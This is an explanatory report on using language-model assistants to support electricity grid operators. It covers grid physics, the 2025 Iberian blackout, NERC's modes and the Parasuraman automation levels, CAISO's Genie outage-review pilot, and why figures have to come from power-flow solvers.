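# Generative AI as decision support for electricity grid operators

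## How operators run a power grid, and what a language model adds

Decision support for electricity grid operators is software that helps the people in a control room understand the state of the grid and choose what to do about it. Grid companies have used such software for decades. A newer kind, the assistant, uses a large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to answer an operator's questions or propose actions in ordinary language. In this report, "operator" means the person on shift who makes decisions about a grid or a power plant, and "grid company" means the organisation that runs a transmission or distribution network or balances a region.

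Grid operators already work under strict limits and short deadlines and use a lot of calculation software, and the value of an AI assistant depends on how well it works within those constraints and alongside that software.

### What has to stay within limits

Operators keep frequency, voltage and the loading of lines and transformers within set bounds.

Frequency comes from rotation. The large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, in Europe at 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) and in North America at 60. The grid itself stores almost no electricity, so generation has to match consumption at every moment. When a power station drops out, the remaining machines cover the gap with the energy of their own rotation, and they slow down. The initial rate of fall is roughly

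df/dt = f₀ · ΔP / (2 · H · S)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP the missing power, S the total rating of the rotating machines, and H their inertia constant, meaning the number of seconds for which their stored rotation could supply their full rated output. With made-up but realistic figures (1,000 MW lost, S of 30,000 MVA, H of 4 seconds) frequency falls by about 0.2 Hz per second and would reach 49 Hz in five seconds if nothing reacted. No person works at that speed. Generators therefore raise their output automatically, and if that fails, relays cut off consumption. In Spain the relays disconnect the pumps of storage plants at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz and start on other customers at 49 Hz, according to Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), an incident report by the company that runs Spain's transmission grid. The operator's job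 is to have enough reserve ready beforehand and to rebuild it afterwards.

Voltage differs at every substation and depends largely on reactive power. Coils and capacitors store energy and release it within each cycle, so some power flows back and forth without doing any work for customers. This is reactive power, measured in megavars (Mvar). Equipment that absorbs it lowers the local voltage, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power while a lightly loaded one supplies it, so voltage tends to rise when power transfers fall. Operators can connect shunt reactors (large coils that absorb reactive power) or capacitors, switch lines, and adjust transformers, while many generators regulate voltage automatically. In Great Britain, NESO, the grid company that balances the system, relies on advance planning, obligations on all generators, compliance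 tests, network equipment and control-room action.

The loading limit depends mostly on heat. Current warms a line, the metal expands, and the line sags towards whatever is underneath. Operators cannot choose which line power flows down, because it divides among all available paths according to each path's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). They change flows indirectly, by switching lines in or out or by changing how much each generator produces (redispatch).

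### Who decides, and how fast

Power plant operators start and stop the units, follow the output schedule and protect the machinery. Transmission operators run the high-voltage grid and, in most of Europe, balance supply and demand across the whole system. They can order a plant to change its output, connect and disconnect lines, and agree changes to cross-border exchanges with neighbouring control rooms. In much of North America, a regional organisation does the balancing while other companies own the lines. Distribution operators run the lower-voltage networks that reach homes and businesses. Most of their work is rerouting power around damaged equipment, sending out crews and restoring power to customers after an outage.

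Each control room has incomplete information about the parts of the grid that the others run. Red Eléctrica has no measurements from generating units below 1 MW, including household solar panels. On 28 April 2025, nearly 700 MW of this generation went offline in the minutes before the Iberian blackout, and operators in Red Eléctrica's transmission control room could see this only as an unexplained rise in demand.

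The division of labour also depends on how quickly a response is needed. A protective relay measures current and voltage at one piece of equipment and opens a circuit breaker when the values indicate a fault, such as a short circuit, typically within a tenth of a second. Automatic regulators on generators respond over seconds. Operators need minutes, since they have to notice a change, work out what it means, perhaps telephone a plant or the grid operator in a neighbouring country, and then switch equipment. Starting a cold power plant takes longer still, so planners decide a day ahead which units must run and revise the choice as forecasts improve. They schedule maintenance outages weeks in advance.

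### From measurement to alarm

Data reach the operator through a chain of programs, starting with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). SCADA collects measurements and breaker positions from substations every few seconds and carries the operator's switching commands back, but it is too slow to show an oscillation properly. Phasor measurement units record voltage and current many times a second with precise time stamps, but only some substations have them. Red Eléctrica had no phasor data from two substations where generation tripped during the blackout, so it reconstructed the voltages there from SCADA readings and data from a neighbouring substation.

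Raw measurements contain errors and gaps, and they contradict one another. State estimation turns them into one consistent picture. It looks for the set of voltages and phase angles x, covering every node of the grid, that fits the measurements best, usually by minimising

Σ (zᵢ − hᵢ(x))² / σᵢ²

where zᵢ is a measurement, hᵢ(x) the value that it should have if x were the true state, and σᵢ the expected error of that instrument. Good instruments therefore count for more than poor ones, and a reading that fits nothing else stands out as suspect.

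Operators then use a power flow program to analyze that state and hypothetical ones. Given what each generator produces and each customer draws, the program solves the network's equations for all voltages and flows. A common approximation for the flow on a line between nodes i and j is (θᵢ − θⱼ) / xᵢⱼ, the difference in phase angle across the line divided by the line's reactance (the main part of its impedance). Two identical lines between the same two substations have the same angle difference and reactance, so they carry equal power. In this report, "solver" means any conventional program that computes flows, voltages or dispatch from equations like these.

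Contingency analysis uses the solver to test the possible loss of each line, generator or transformer, known as a contingency. The program removes each one from the model in turn, recalculates the flows and lists every limit that the loss would break. On a large grid, it runs thousands of cases every few minutes. Finally, alarms alert the operator when a breaker opens, a voltage crosses a threshold or a contingency appears on the list. One serious fault can set off so many alarms at once that the operator cannot read them all.

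### N-1 security

Contingency analysis checks whether a grid meets the N-1 security rule. A grid with N elements is N-1 secure if it stays within its limits after losing any one of them.

Suppose two identical parallel lines, each rated 100 MW, carry 60 MW each from a region with cheap generation to a city. Each line is at 60% of its rating, so nothing on the operator's screen looks wrong. But if one line trips, all 120 MW moves to the other, which is then 20 MW over its limit. That line heats up and sags, and it may trip as well, in which case the city loses the entire supply. To be N-1 secure, the transfer has to fall by 20 MW beforehand, to 50 MW on each line. The operator does this by redispatch, reducing output by 20 MW at the cheap generators and increasing it by 20 MW at more expensive ones near the city. For n identical parallel lines of rating R, the secure transfer is (n − 1) ·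 R, so these two lines can securely carry 100 MW in total, the rating of a single line. The second line ensures that those 100 MW still reach the city if either line trips.

Actual practice can be less strict than this example. Many lines can bear an overload for some minutes, so a grid company may let operators wait and redispatch only after a line trips, if they can do so in time. Real grids are also meshed, so losing one line changes the flows on dozens of others by unequal amounts, and voltage limits can bind before thermal ones do. Operators therefore leave the calculation to a solver. The example still shows how any adviser, human or software, can mislead with a true answer. If asked how the grid stands, the adviser could correctly say that both lines are within their limits, but an operator who acted on that answer would leave the city one fault away from a blackout.

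### The language model and its attachments

A large language model is a program that takes in text and predicts the likely next word, or piece of a word, repeating that step to produce whole answers. Its developers set its internal values by training it on vast amounts of text. This process does not solve the equations of a particular grid. A current model will very probably get the two-line sum right, but it cannot work out the flows on a national network from a description in words, and a figure in megawatts that comes straight from the model is only plausible-looking text.

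Most assistants therefore combine the model with other software. Retrieval software searches stored documents, such as operating procedures, equipment manuals or shift logs, and adds the passages that match a question to the model's input. The model can then base its answer on the grid company's own rule for a particular substation, if the search finds the right passage and the document is up to date.

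A tool call is a structured request from the model for another program to do a task and return the result. When an operator asks what happens if one of the two lines trips, the model writes the request, a solver computes the 120 MW, and the model includes that number in its reply.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It calls a tool, uses the result to choose the next step, and repeats this until the task is complete. If asked to find a secure dispatch for the two lines, it might run the contingency analysis, find the overload, shift 20 MW between generators, and rerun the analysis to check the new dispatch.

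A digital twin is a computer model of the grid that is updated with the grid's measurements. An operator or an agent can use it to test an action before taking it on the real grid. It differs from a planning model mainly in that it tracks the grid's current state, and a test is only as reliable as the match between the twin and the grid. If the twin shows a breaker as closed when it is open in the field, the test results are for a grid with different connections from the real one.

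A hallucination is a statement by a language model that reads as fact but has no basis in its sources. In a control room, it could be a made-up line rating or switching rule. Retrieval and tool calls make such errors less likely but don't eliminate them, because the model still writes the sentence that reports the retrieved rule or the solver's number, and could misstate either.

A language model adds to the older chain of software mainly by handling text. Solvers already calculate flows and list violations, more reliably than any language model could. But procedures, shift logs, maintenance notes and messages from neighbouring control rooms are written in prose, and an operator under pressure has to read them and combine them with the solvers' numbers. Software that can take a question in plain words, run the right study and show the result beside the relevant rule could save minutes, though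 whether that helps depends on what is happening to the grid.

### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power, some for up to 16 hours. A 49-member expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid companies, published its final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's summary page, *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel concluded that many factors interacted, including oscillations, gaps in the control of voltage and reactive power, and generators that disconnected. This was the first European blackout that began with voltage running too high. The most detailed published log of the control room's decisions is in Red Eléctrica's own report, but the company is an interested party and attributes most of the trouble to generators.

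The Spanish grid company made one relevant decision well before the last half hour. A generating unit in Andalusia, in southern Spain, had become unavailable the evening before, and another unit replaced it overnight. In the morning the company ran its security assessments and concluded that no replacement was needed for the rest of the day, according to ENTSO-E's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (2025), a presentation of the panel's earlier factual findings.

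At 12:03 power and voltage across the peninsula began to oscillate at about 0.6 Hz, and continued for nearly five minutes. Voltages at some substations swung by as much as 30 kV. Following a protocol agreed with France, the operators switched in extra lines, cut the export to France by 800 MW and set the direct-current link between the two countries to a constant 1,000 MW. Because the oscillation had lowered average voltage, they also disconnected shunt reactors. The oscillation returned at 12:16, and they disconnected more reactors. At 12:19 a slower oscillation of 0.2 Hz began, a known pattern in which distant parts of the European grid move against one another. The operators cut exports to France again, to 1,000 MW, and reduced exports to Portugal from 2,545 to 2,000 MW.

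These measures damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, partly because lines carrying less power absorbed less reactive power. The cuts in output also fell mostly on solar plants in the south, because the balancing process picks the cheapest offers nationwide. Under Spanish rules, those plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so they absorbed less when they produced less. A study of the effect on voltage could have informed the choice of which plants to turn down, though the operators had a few minutes at most and were right to damp the oscillations first.

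Red Eléctrica maintains that its measures worked every time. EPRI, the American power industry's research institute, takes the recurrence of the oscillations as proof that the measures treated the symptoms but not the cause. Both claims can be true, but EPRI's is more useful for judging what an adviser might have contributed. Red Eléctrica's later analysis pointed to a single solar plant in the province of Badajoz, running at about 250 MW, as the likely source of the 0.6 Hz oscillation. If the operators had known that at 12:10, they could have called the plant. But finding such a source quickly takes high-resolution measurements and signal analysis, and a language model could at best have brought the result to someone's attention.

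By 12:22 voltages were rising across Spain, still within limits, and the operators began to reconnect reactors. They lost time at this stage that they might have used. About 58% of Spanish reactor capacity was in service at 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing on its conclusions. Spanish operators switch reactors by hand, one decision at a time, and could not connect the rest before the collapse. They also had no real-time view of the gap between the reactive power the system required and the amount generators supplied, as pv magazine reported from the final report. Several large conventional plants were supplying less voltage support than the rules required.

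An assistant would have been useful at 12:24 if it had pointed out that voltage was climbing, that 40% of the reactors stood idle and that generators were under-delivering. But nobody was measuring the gap, so an assistant could not have reported it. Once someone does measure it, an ordinary display can show it. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel asked for this kind of display, showing operators their reactive power margins in real time, and for automatic control of the reactors, so that operators would no longer have to decide when to use them.

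In those same minutes the control room decided to start more conventional plants that could regulate voltage. The gas plant it chose in Andalusia needed an hour and a half to start and would have reached minimum output at 14:00. To have such a plant running at 12:33, the control room would have had to order it by about 11:00, an hour before the first large oscillation. Red Eléctrica's own report weakens the company's claim that at noon there was no sign of what was coming. A faint 0.6 Hz oscillation had been present since 10:30, and shortly after 11:00, during a rapid rise in voltage, railway transformers tripped at two substations near Zaragoza, which the company called a prelude. It is doubtful that anyone, with or without an assistant, would have read those signs correctly that morning. Still, late morning was the last time advice could have brought another plant onto the grid by 12:33.

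From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed steadily. Large renewable plants lowered their output by about 500 MW, and smaller units ramped down or dropped off the grid. The disconnections began after that, and the times below are from the panel.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips; 355 MW of generation lost |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants in Badajoz trip; 727 MW lost |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces trip; 928 MW lost |
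| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are open |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops exporting |

Each lost plant had been absorbing reactive power, so each trip pushed the voltage up and brought the next plant closer to its own trip setting. Spain had left little margin for this, because it allowed its 400 kV grid to run at up to 435 kV, against 420 kV in the harmonised European range, and required some generators to stay connected only up to that same 435 kV. In the third wave of trips, Red Eléctrica recorded intervals of 80, 27, 233, 200 and 40 milliseconds. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025), an engineering analysis, puts the cascade at about 30 seconds. An operator could not have finished reading a one-paragraph recommendation in that time, let alone carried it out. The automatic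 defences also failed, because they were built to stop a fall in frequency by cutting off consumption, which raises voltage further.

Red Eléctrica argued that the event went far beyond the N-1 criterion and counted it as N-12. That count favors the company, since it includes side effects of the operators' own protocol and treats trips that caused one another as separate failures. It does show a limit of the standard check, though. A contingency analysis like the one used for the two lines removes one element, solves for the resulting steady state and moves on to the next, but it does not trace relays that trip in sequence as the voltage rises. An assistant that ran such an analysis at 12:25 might have reported that the grid was secure, and by that test it would have been correct.

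## The tasks given to assistants, and the line between advice and control

Spanish operators worked with two kinds of software on the day of the blackout. Displays and solvers gave them information and left the decisions to them, while relays and regulators acted on the grid directly. An assistant built on a language model could take either role or something in between, and people use the phrase "decision support" for most of that range. The assistant's role determines which of its mistakes an operator can still catch.

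### What counts as decision support

Software is decision support if it informs an operator's choice and leaves the choice with the operator. This requires that nothing on the grid change until the operator deliberately changes it, and that the operator have enough information and time to choose differently.

In the example of the two parallel lines that carry 60 MW each, an assistant runs a contingency analysis, reports that the transfer has to fall by 20 MW, and suggests a pair of generators for the redispatch. This is decision support, because the operator can check the solver's result against the line ratings and pick other generators. If the assistant sends the new output instructions to the generators itself, it is controlling the grid, even if the instructions are identical and the operator sees an explanation a second later.

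The same software can be decision support in one hour and something closer to control in the next, because how much choice the operator has depends on the circumstances. An operator who receives a recommendation with a page of solver results has plenty of choice on a quiet afternoon, but may have almost none when voltage is climbing and dozens of alarms are unread. This makes it harder to judge whether the operator has a real choice than to check whether the software's recommendations would take effect if the operator left the room.

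### Three modes and ten levels

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's mandatory grid reliability standards, named three modes for AI in grid operation in a 2024 white paper: decision-making support, co-pilot and active control. The plainest reading is that software in the first mode supplies information and predictions, a co-pilot prepares or recommends actions for the operator to approve, and software in active control acts on the grid by itself.

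A grid company can easily write NERC's three modes into a policy, but the second, "co-pilot", is harder to apply, partly because the word is also used in marketing. The California grid company whose trial is described below calls its assistant a co-pilot, although the tool mostly finds documents and flags odd entries, which fits the first mode better.

An older, finer scheme, set out in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000) by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, divides a task into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). A designer can automate each stage to a different degree, and control rooms already do so very unevenly. SCADA gathers the measurements, and state estimation and contingency analysis do most of the analysing, but a person chooses the action whenever the decision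 can wait a few minutes. A protective relay automates all four stages.

For the later stages the three researchers used a scale of ten levels. The grid examples in the right-hand column are illustrations added here.

| Level | What the computer does | What that could look like on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The operator works out a redispatch alone |
| 2 | Offers all the options | A list of every generator that could move |
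| 3 | Narrows them to a few | Three redispatches that clear the overload |
| 4 | Suggests one | The cheapest of the three, with reasons |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | A completed order that waits for a click |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | An order that goes out in two minutes unless refused |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | A relay that trips a line and raises an alarm |
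| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | A voltage regulator whose settings are on a display page |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Switching software that reports only what it scores as important |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Switching software with no report and no override |

Advice ends between levels 5 and 6, because only from level 6 upwards does the grid change if the operator does nothing.

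The three researchers accepted a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, provided that the software was reliable. They wanted less for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences, unless a person would have no time to respond. Grid companies had come to divide work between relays and people in much the same way through practice. Khuhro, an executive at a software vendor, reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, an account of a 2026 conference panel, that EPRI uses a similar sequence for assistants, in which operators make sense of the situation, decide, and then act, with a person involved throughout and manual control preserved.

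### Three hard cases

**An assistant that hides alarms it scores as unimportant** can in effect control the grid. If it hides the contingency warning for the two parallel lines because both are at 60% of their rating, nothing on the screen suggests that the operator has a decision to make, and the transfer stays at 120 MW. Yet nothing on the grid moves if the operator leaves the room, so by that check the assistant only advises, and NERC's mildest mode would seem to cover it.

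The four-stage scheme handles this case better than the three modes do. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished highlighting, which leaves the raw information in view, from filtering, which removes some of it, and they counted filtering as the higher degree of automation. An assistant that lists the serious alarms first is decision support, but one that hides alarms is making some of the operator's decisions, unless the screen shows how many are hidden and lets the operator restore them at once. Even then, an overloaded operator may never look at the hidden alarms, so a careful grid company would exempt some classes of alarm, such as N-1 violations, from hiding.

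A switching order is the written sequence of steps for taking equipment out of service safely. It specifies which breakers to open, in what order, and what to isolate and earth before a crew touches anything. An assistant that fills in a switching order and waits for a click works at level 5 and in NERC's co-pilot mode. It is still giving advice, because nothing happens without the click.

A finished order that the operator approves with a click is weaker advice than it appears, because writing the order used to be part of checking it. An operator who fills in the form by hand has to look up each breaker, and will probably notice that the other parallel line is already out for maintenance and that opening this one would black out the city. A finished order removes that reason to look. The operator still has a choice only if the screen shows the current breaker positions beside the steps and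 there is time to compare them. Approval can also become a habit, but that is a problem for oversight rules more than for the definition of advice.

An assistant whose proposal takes effect unless the operator refuses it is exercising control rather than giving advice. If the operator has two minutes to refuse and is on the telephone to a power plant when they run out, the grid changes anyway. The veto only limits the damage that the software can do.

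Such a design can still be a good one. After the Spanish blackout, the expert panel asked for automatic control of the reactors that operators had been connecting by hand. A rule that connects a reactor when voltage stays above a threshold, with or without a veto, might have served the operators better than any recommendation. Engineers can test such a rule against nearly every situation it will meet, but nobody can do that for a language model that takes free text as input. If a grid company labels level 6 software as decision support, it may test the software only to the standard of advice and then give it control.

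### Genie at the California ISO

The best-documented assistant in the electricity industry reviews requests to take equipment out of service. It belongs to the California Independent System Operator (CAISO), a grid company that balances electricity supply and demand for about 80% of California. CAISO is also the reliability coordinator for much of the western United States, which means it checks that the plans of many neighbouring grid companies are secure when taken together. The outages it reviews are of lines, transformers and generators. Most are planned for maintenance, and customers would normally notice nothing. Press reports in 2025 were referring to these outages when they announced that California would be the first state to manage power outages with AI.

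Across the area that CAISO coordinates, more than 500 new requests for generator outages and 200 for transmission outages arrive every day, and about 3,000 outages are active at any time, according to Khuhro. A request may be submitted 90 to 120 days ahead and goes through several reviews before the day of the outage. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, by Abdul-Rahman, CAISO's chief information officer, and Gopinathan, its senior adviser on power systems technology, reports that requests to CAISO's own area peak in spring and autumn. It compares the work to airport security, where staff have to check every item because one mistake can be expensive. If an outage is entered with the wrong line or hours, the market's calculations and the security studies will use incorrect grid conditions.

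Staff did this checking mostly by hand. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, reported in July 2025 that staff in several departments read each request, looked for similar past outages, searched hundreds of PDF procedures for the ones that applied, typed values into CAISO's grid software and ran calculations to see the effect. Khuhro says this took about 40 hours of analysts' time for each day of outages. Spread over 700 requests, that is less than three and a half minutes each, so analysts must have looked at many requests only briefly and at a few for much longer.

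Genie is a product of Open Access Technology International (OATI), which also supplies CAISO's outage management software. When OATI announced the pilot, it claimed to be launching the world's first generative and agentic AI platform built for the energy industry, but said only that CAISO would evaluate it. OATI first held sessions with more than 200 CAISO staff to find out where the work was slow. It then adapted its models to CAISO's past outages, procedures and dictionary of operating terms, and wrote artificial test cases. The models run in OATI's data centres, which already held CAISO's outage data.

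The dictionary helps Genie interpret grid abbreviations correctly. A general chatbot asked which outages affect "COI" may interpret the letters as "certificate of insurance", but Genie has to return outages that affect the California-Oregon Intertie, a group of high-voltage lines. When a reviewer asks which maintenance requests could limit the intertie tomorrow, retrieval software finds the relevant requests and procedures, and sometimes public price data, and the model writes an answer that refers to them.

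In the summer of 2025, CAISO staff were testing four agents one at a time so that they could trace any error to a single task. According to Latitude Media, one agent extracts keywords from requests and the attached free-text notes, and flags discrepancies. Another searches for past outages with similar equipment, location and procedures. A third assembles a nightly report for the transmission, generation and reliability departments. Genie can also pick out the few documents and paragraphs relevant to a particular request.

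By the time of the 2026 panel, OATI was presenting a rearranged set:

- A workflow agent reviews the next day's outages each night and writes a report with the anomalies marked.
- An advisor agent answers questions about procedures and past data, with citations.
- A recon agent watches critical outages continuously and raises an alert when conditions change.
- Further agents, which OATI calls autonomous, combine these functions and start when an event or the coordinating software triggers them.

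Staff use a chat window, the nightly reports, and a map that shows how much spare generating capacity each balancing area has. Most of these functions fall under gathering and analysis in the four-stage scheme. Only the recommended next steps that Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan had planned for the prototype come close to the choosing stage, and the two wrote that such suggestions would remain advisory. None of the agents described in public switches any equipment. The word "autonomous" refers to how an agent starts, not to whether it has authority over equipment.

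The main result Khuhro reports is that Genie analyses more than 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. He adds that looking up a procedure or a substation diagram now takes seconds instead of minutes, and that the map of capacity margins gives staff a view they did not have before. His source for these results is a presentation by Gopinathan, so they are CAISO's claims, relayed by the vendor.

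Eight minutes for 500 requests, or about one second each, is the computer's processing time. Reviewers still have to read the report and decide, so the figure does not show how much time people save. Measuring that would require comparing the 40 hours analysts spent before Genie with the hours they spend now, which the published account does not give. In July 2025 OATI said that review time would be the first measure of success and that CAISO was still working out a baseline. Neither organisation has published how many of the flagged anomalies were real or how many bad requests went unflagged. Those two rates matter more than speed, because staff will stop reading the flags if most are false, and a request that Genie misses will look safer than it did when a person had to read everything.

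OATI aimed to have the pilot inside CAISO's outage management application by December 2025, and Khuhro writes that Genie is now live in production and in daily use. CAISO's own article dates from the prototype phase, before testing, review and executive approval. Reviewers probably do use the nightly reports routinely, because Khuhro is describing a talk a CAISO adviser gave to engineers, who could easily have contradicted a false claim. Khuhro's further claim, that the deployment proves the product in "a live control room", goes beyond these results, which mostly concern paperwork done the night before. Operators on shift benefit directly from faster lookups and indirectly from cleaner outage data.

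### Other uses, and what is only announced

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), an American government laboratory, presented ChatGrid in 2024. A user types a question about the grid, such as which lines are most heavily loaded, and a language model turns it into a database query whose result appears on a map, so the user does not need to learn a query language. The public demonstration uses synthetic data, meaning an invented grid with realistic properties, so it has no stale measurements, mislabelled breakers or contradictory readings. It shows that the translation can work, but gives little evidence of how the tool would perform in a control room. eGridGPT, an assistant from the laboratory then called NREL, is also a research project rather than a deployed tool.

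The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for about 90% of the state's electricity consumption. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes three tools, none of which is a language model. Two are in service and use conventional machine learning to forecast the charge of batteries and the consumption of large flexible customers two hours, a day and a week ahead. The third, still in development, looks for pricing errors caused by bad input data, some of which had gone undetected for more than six months.

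ERCOT's paper lists potential uses of language models. Some are modest, such as answering staff questions about equipment and procedures. Others would involve the model in the most stressful decisions an operator makes, by having it interpret live measurements and recommend emergency actions such as disconnecting customers. The paper warns that the probabilistic nature of language models limits their reliability in critical applications, and it does not report that ERCOT uses them as control-room assistants. It also proposes locating the source of an oscillation from the way the signal travels through the network, which would have been relevant in Spain. ERCOT would do that with ordinary machine learning trained on labelled examples.

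The survey NERC ran for its white paper is two years old and predates the Genie pilot, so it may not show how common assistants are now. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, October 2026) names demand forecasting and the ranking of maintenance work as the applications in use at American electricity companies. It reports that uneven outputs, or outputs nobody can audit, were holding back wider deployment. One expert told Wilden that most companies could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. Regulators have started to ask similar questions in New York, as Walton (2026) reports in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, and in Arizona, where Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026) describes an inquiry.

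Even less has been published about assistants outside the United States, at least in English. A working group at CIGRE, the international association of power-system engineers, studied AI in network operation from 2022 to 2024, and its report covers machine learning in general. Grid companies elsewhere may well be running assistants they have not described publicly. But no published account of a deployment in another country is as detailed as Genie's, so a comparison between countries would be guesswork.

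Funding is growing faster than deployment. The Genesis Mission, a US Department of Energy programme to apply AI to science and engineering, announced 278 awards in July 2026. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes the grid projects as tools for managing operations, speeding up studies of new connections and supporting operators in real time. Most of the 278 awards went to small first-phase teams, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, and the list also covers chip design, minerals and fusion. By 8 October the total for the whole programme had reached 297, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). None of these awards is evidence that grid operators are using the tools.

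One of the larger grid awards funds GridFM, a model of the grid rather than a conversational assistant. Brookhaven National Laboratory leads the three-year, $14.2 million project, with partners that include New York's grid company and several utilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *BNL to Lead Development of AI-Based Electric Grid Model*. The project aims to run a billion simulations a day of new demand joining the grid. The laboratory trains its grid models on voltages, power and frequency instead of text, its chief AI scientist explains in R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*. He claims they can be up to a thousand times faster than conventional studies. If that holds up, such a model would act as a very fast approximate solver, and an assistant might one day call it as a tool.

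### How far to go

Some people who build and buy these tools would limit language models to work on documents and studies, at least for now, while others want them to assist operators in real time.

Experience supports the cautious side. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, concluded in *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that AI has enormous potential that "will not be fully realized overnight". It also listed five needs that a company must meet before it can deploy AI and keep it running. ERCOT describes its data as often incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access, and doubts that many of its staff are ready to build machine-learning tools. At the 2026 panel, PNNL's Alex Anderson said that language models invent types of data and sometimes ignore instructions. Anderson also said that stale data could lead an agent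 to give invalid answers and possibly cause cascading failures on the grid.

Mistakes in outage planning are also easier to catch than mistakes in real-time operation. A planned outage goes through several reviews over weeks or months. If Genie misses a wrong date in the first review, a person or a solver can still find it later, and a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes. In real time, the operator's decision is usually the last check before the equipment moves. An error rate that is tolerable in maintenance planning could therefore be unacceptable in real-time operation.

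Supporters of using assistants in real-time operation say operators need the most help there. EPRI's Vikas Singhvi told the panel that operators face more data and more scenarios, often with less experience of unfamiliar conditions. ERCOT hopes assistants will help operators make faster and more accurate decisions under stress. PNNL is working with Amazon Web Services on tools for fast-moving disruptions, such as deciding where to cut power during a wildfire or how to keep it flowing in a hurricane. It will try them in its own test control centre. The tools combine a language model's pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of grid physics, because PNNL does not trust the language model alone to give physically valid answers. Some expect assistants eventually to do more than advise. Energy Central's *California is set to become the first US state to manage power*, which summarises a report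 in MIT Technology Review, says that Genie could eventually trigger real-time decisions to reroute power. A senior adviser at CAISO was more cautious in the same month, saying he could see agents doing a lot more but did not want to "overhype it".

The disagreement is mostly about whether operators can check a proposal faster than they could have worked it out themselves. PNNL proposes that the agent do part of the checking. In the design Anderson presented, an agent looks for overloads and voltage violations, identifies the transfer paths involved, checks reactive limits and generator settings, and then reruns contingency analysis on its proposed action. This would catch a redispatch that merely moves the overload to another line, but not problems that contingency analysis leaves out, such as the chain of over-voltage trips that brought down the Spanish grid.

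The panel's answer about missed events is less convincing. To test whether a model overlooks something critical, the panellists recommended comparing it with conventional methods and keeping a person as the second line of defence. The comparison is sound, but a person can catch what the assistant missed only by checking the measurements it passed over, and the promised time saving comes largely from not having to check them.

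Singhvi separated process automation, in which a language model produces reports, plans and studies, from decision support, in which AI detects patterns and suggests actions. According to Khuhro's account, many expectations failed because people confused the two. This distinction is more useful than the one between planning and real time. Genie's record is almost entirely in process automation. That record is good reason to let an assistant find a procedure for an operator during an emergency, since the operator can read the passage and see whether it applies. It is much weaker support for letting an assistant recommend which customers to disconnect, a task for which no grid company has yet published results from operational use.

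## How an assistant gets its figures from grid software

An operator can check a quoted procedure by reading it, but to check a figure in megawatts, the operator has to know where it came from. An answer is grounded if each figure in it comes from a measurement, a solver or a named document, rather than from the language model's prediction of text. "Line B is carrying 60 MW" is grounded if the assistant took the 60 from SCADA a few seconds ago. It is ungrounded if the model wrote 60 because numbers of that size often follow such words, even if 60 is correct.

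A grounded answer can still be wrong, because the solver may have analysed the wrong line or used last month's network model.

### Why predicting text cannot replace a solver

The quick formula for the flow on a line, phase-angle difference divided by reactance, leaves out voltage and reactive power. The full AC power-flow equations include both. For every node i of the grid:

Pᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

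Qᵢ = Vᵢ Σⱼ Vⱼ (Gᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ − Bᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ)

Pᵢ and Qᵢ are the active and reactive power entering the grid at node i (generation minus consumption). Vᵢ is the voltage there, and θᵢⱼ is the difference in phase angle between nodes i and j. Gᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ describe how easily current passes between the two nodes. The sum covers node i itself and every node connected to it.

Each node has four quantities (P, Q, V and θ). The solver is given two of them and calculates the other two. At nodes with only customers, P and Q are given, and the solver calculates the voltage and angle. At most generators, P and V are given. One generator, the slack, has a fixed voltage and angle and supplies the remaining power, including the losses, which are unknown until the rest of the problem is solved.

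No formula gives the unknowns directly, so the solver starts with a guess for the voltages and angles. It calculates the power that the guess implies at each node and compares it with the power that should be there. It uses the difference, called the mismatch, to correct the guess, and repeats until the largest mismatch is below a small tolerance, when the solution is said to have converged. If the mismatch never becomes small enough, either the grid has no steady state under those conditions or the method has failed to find one.

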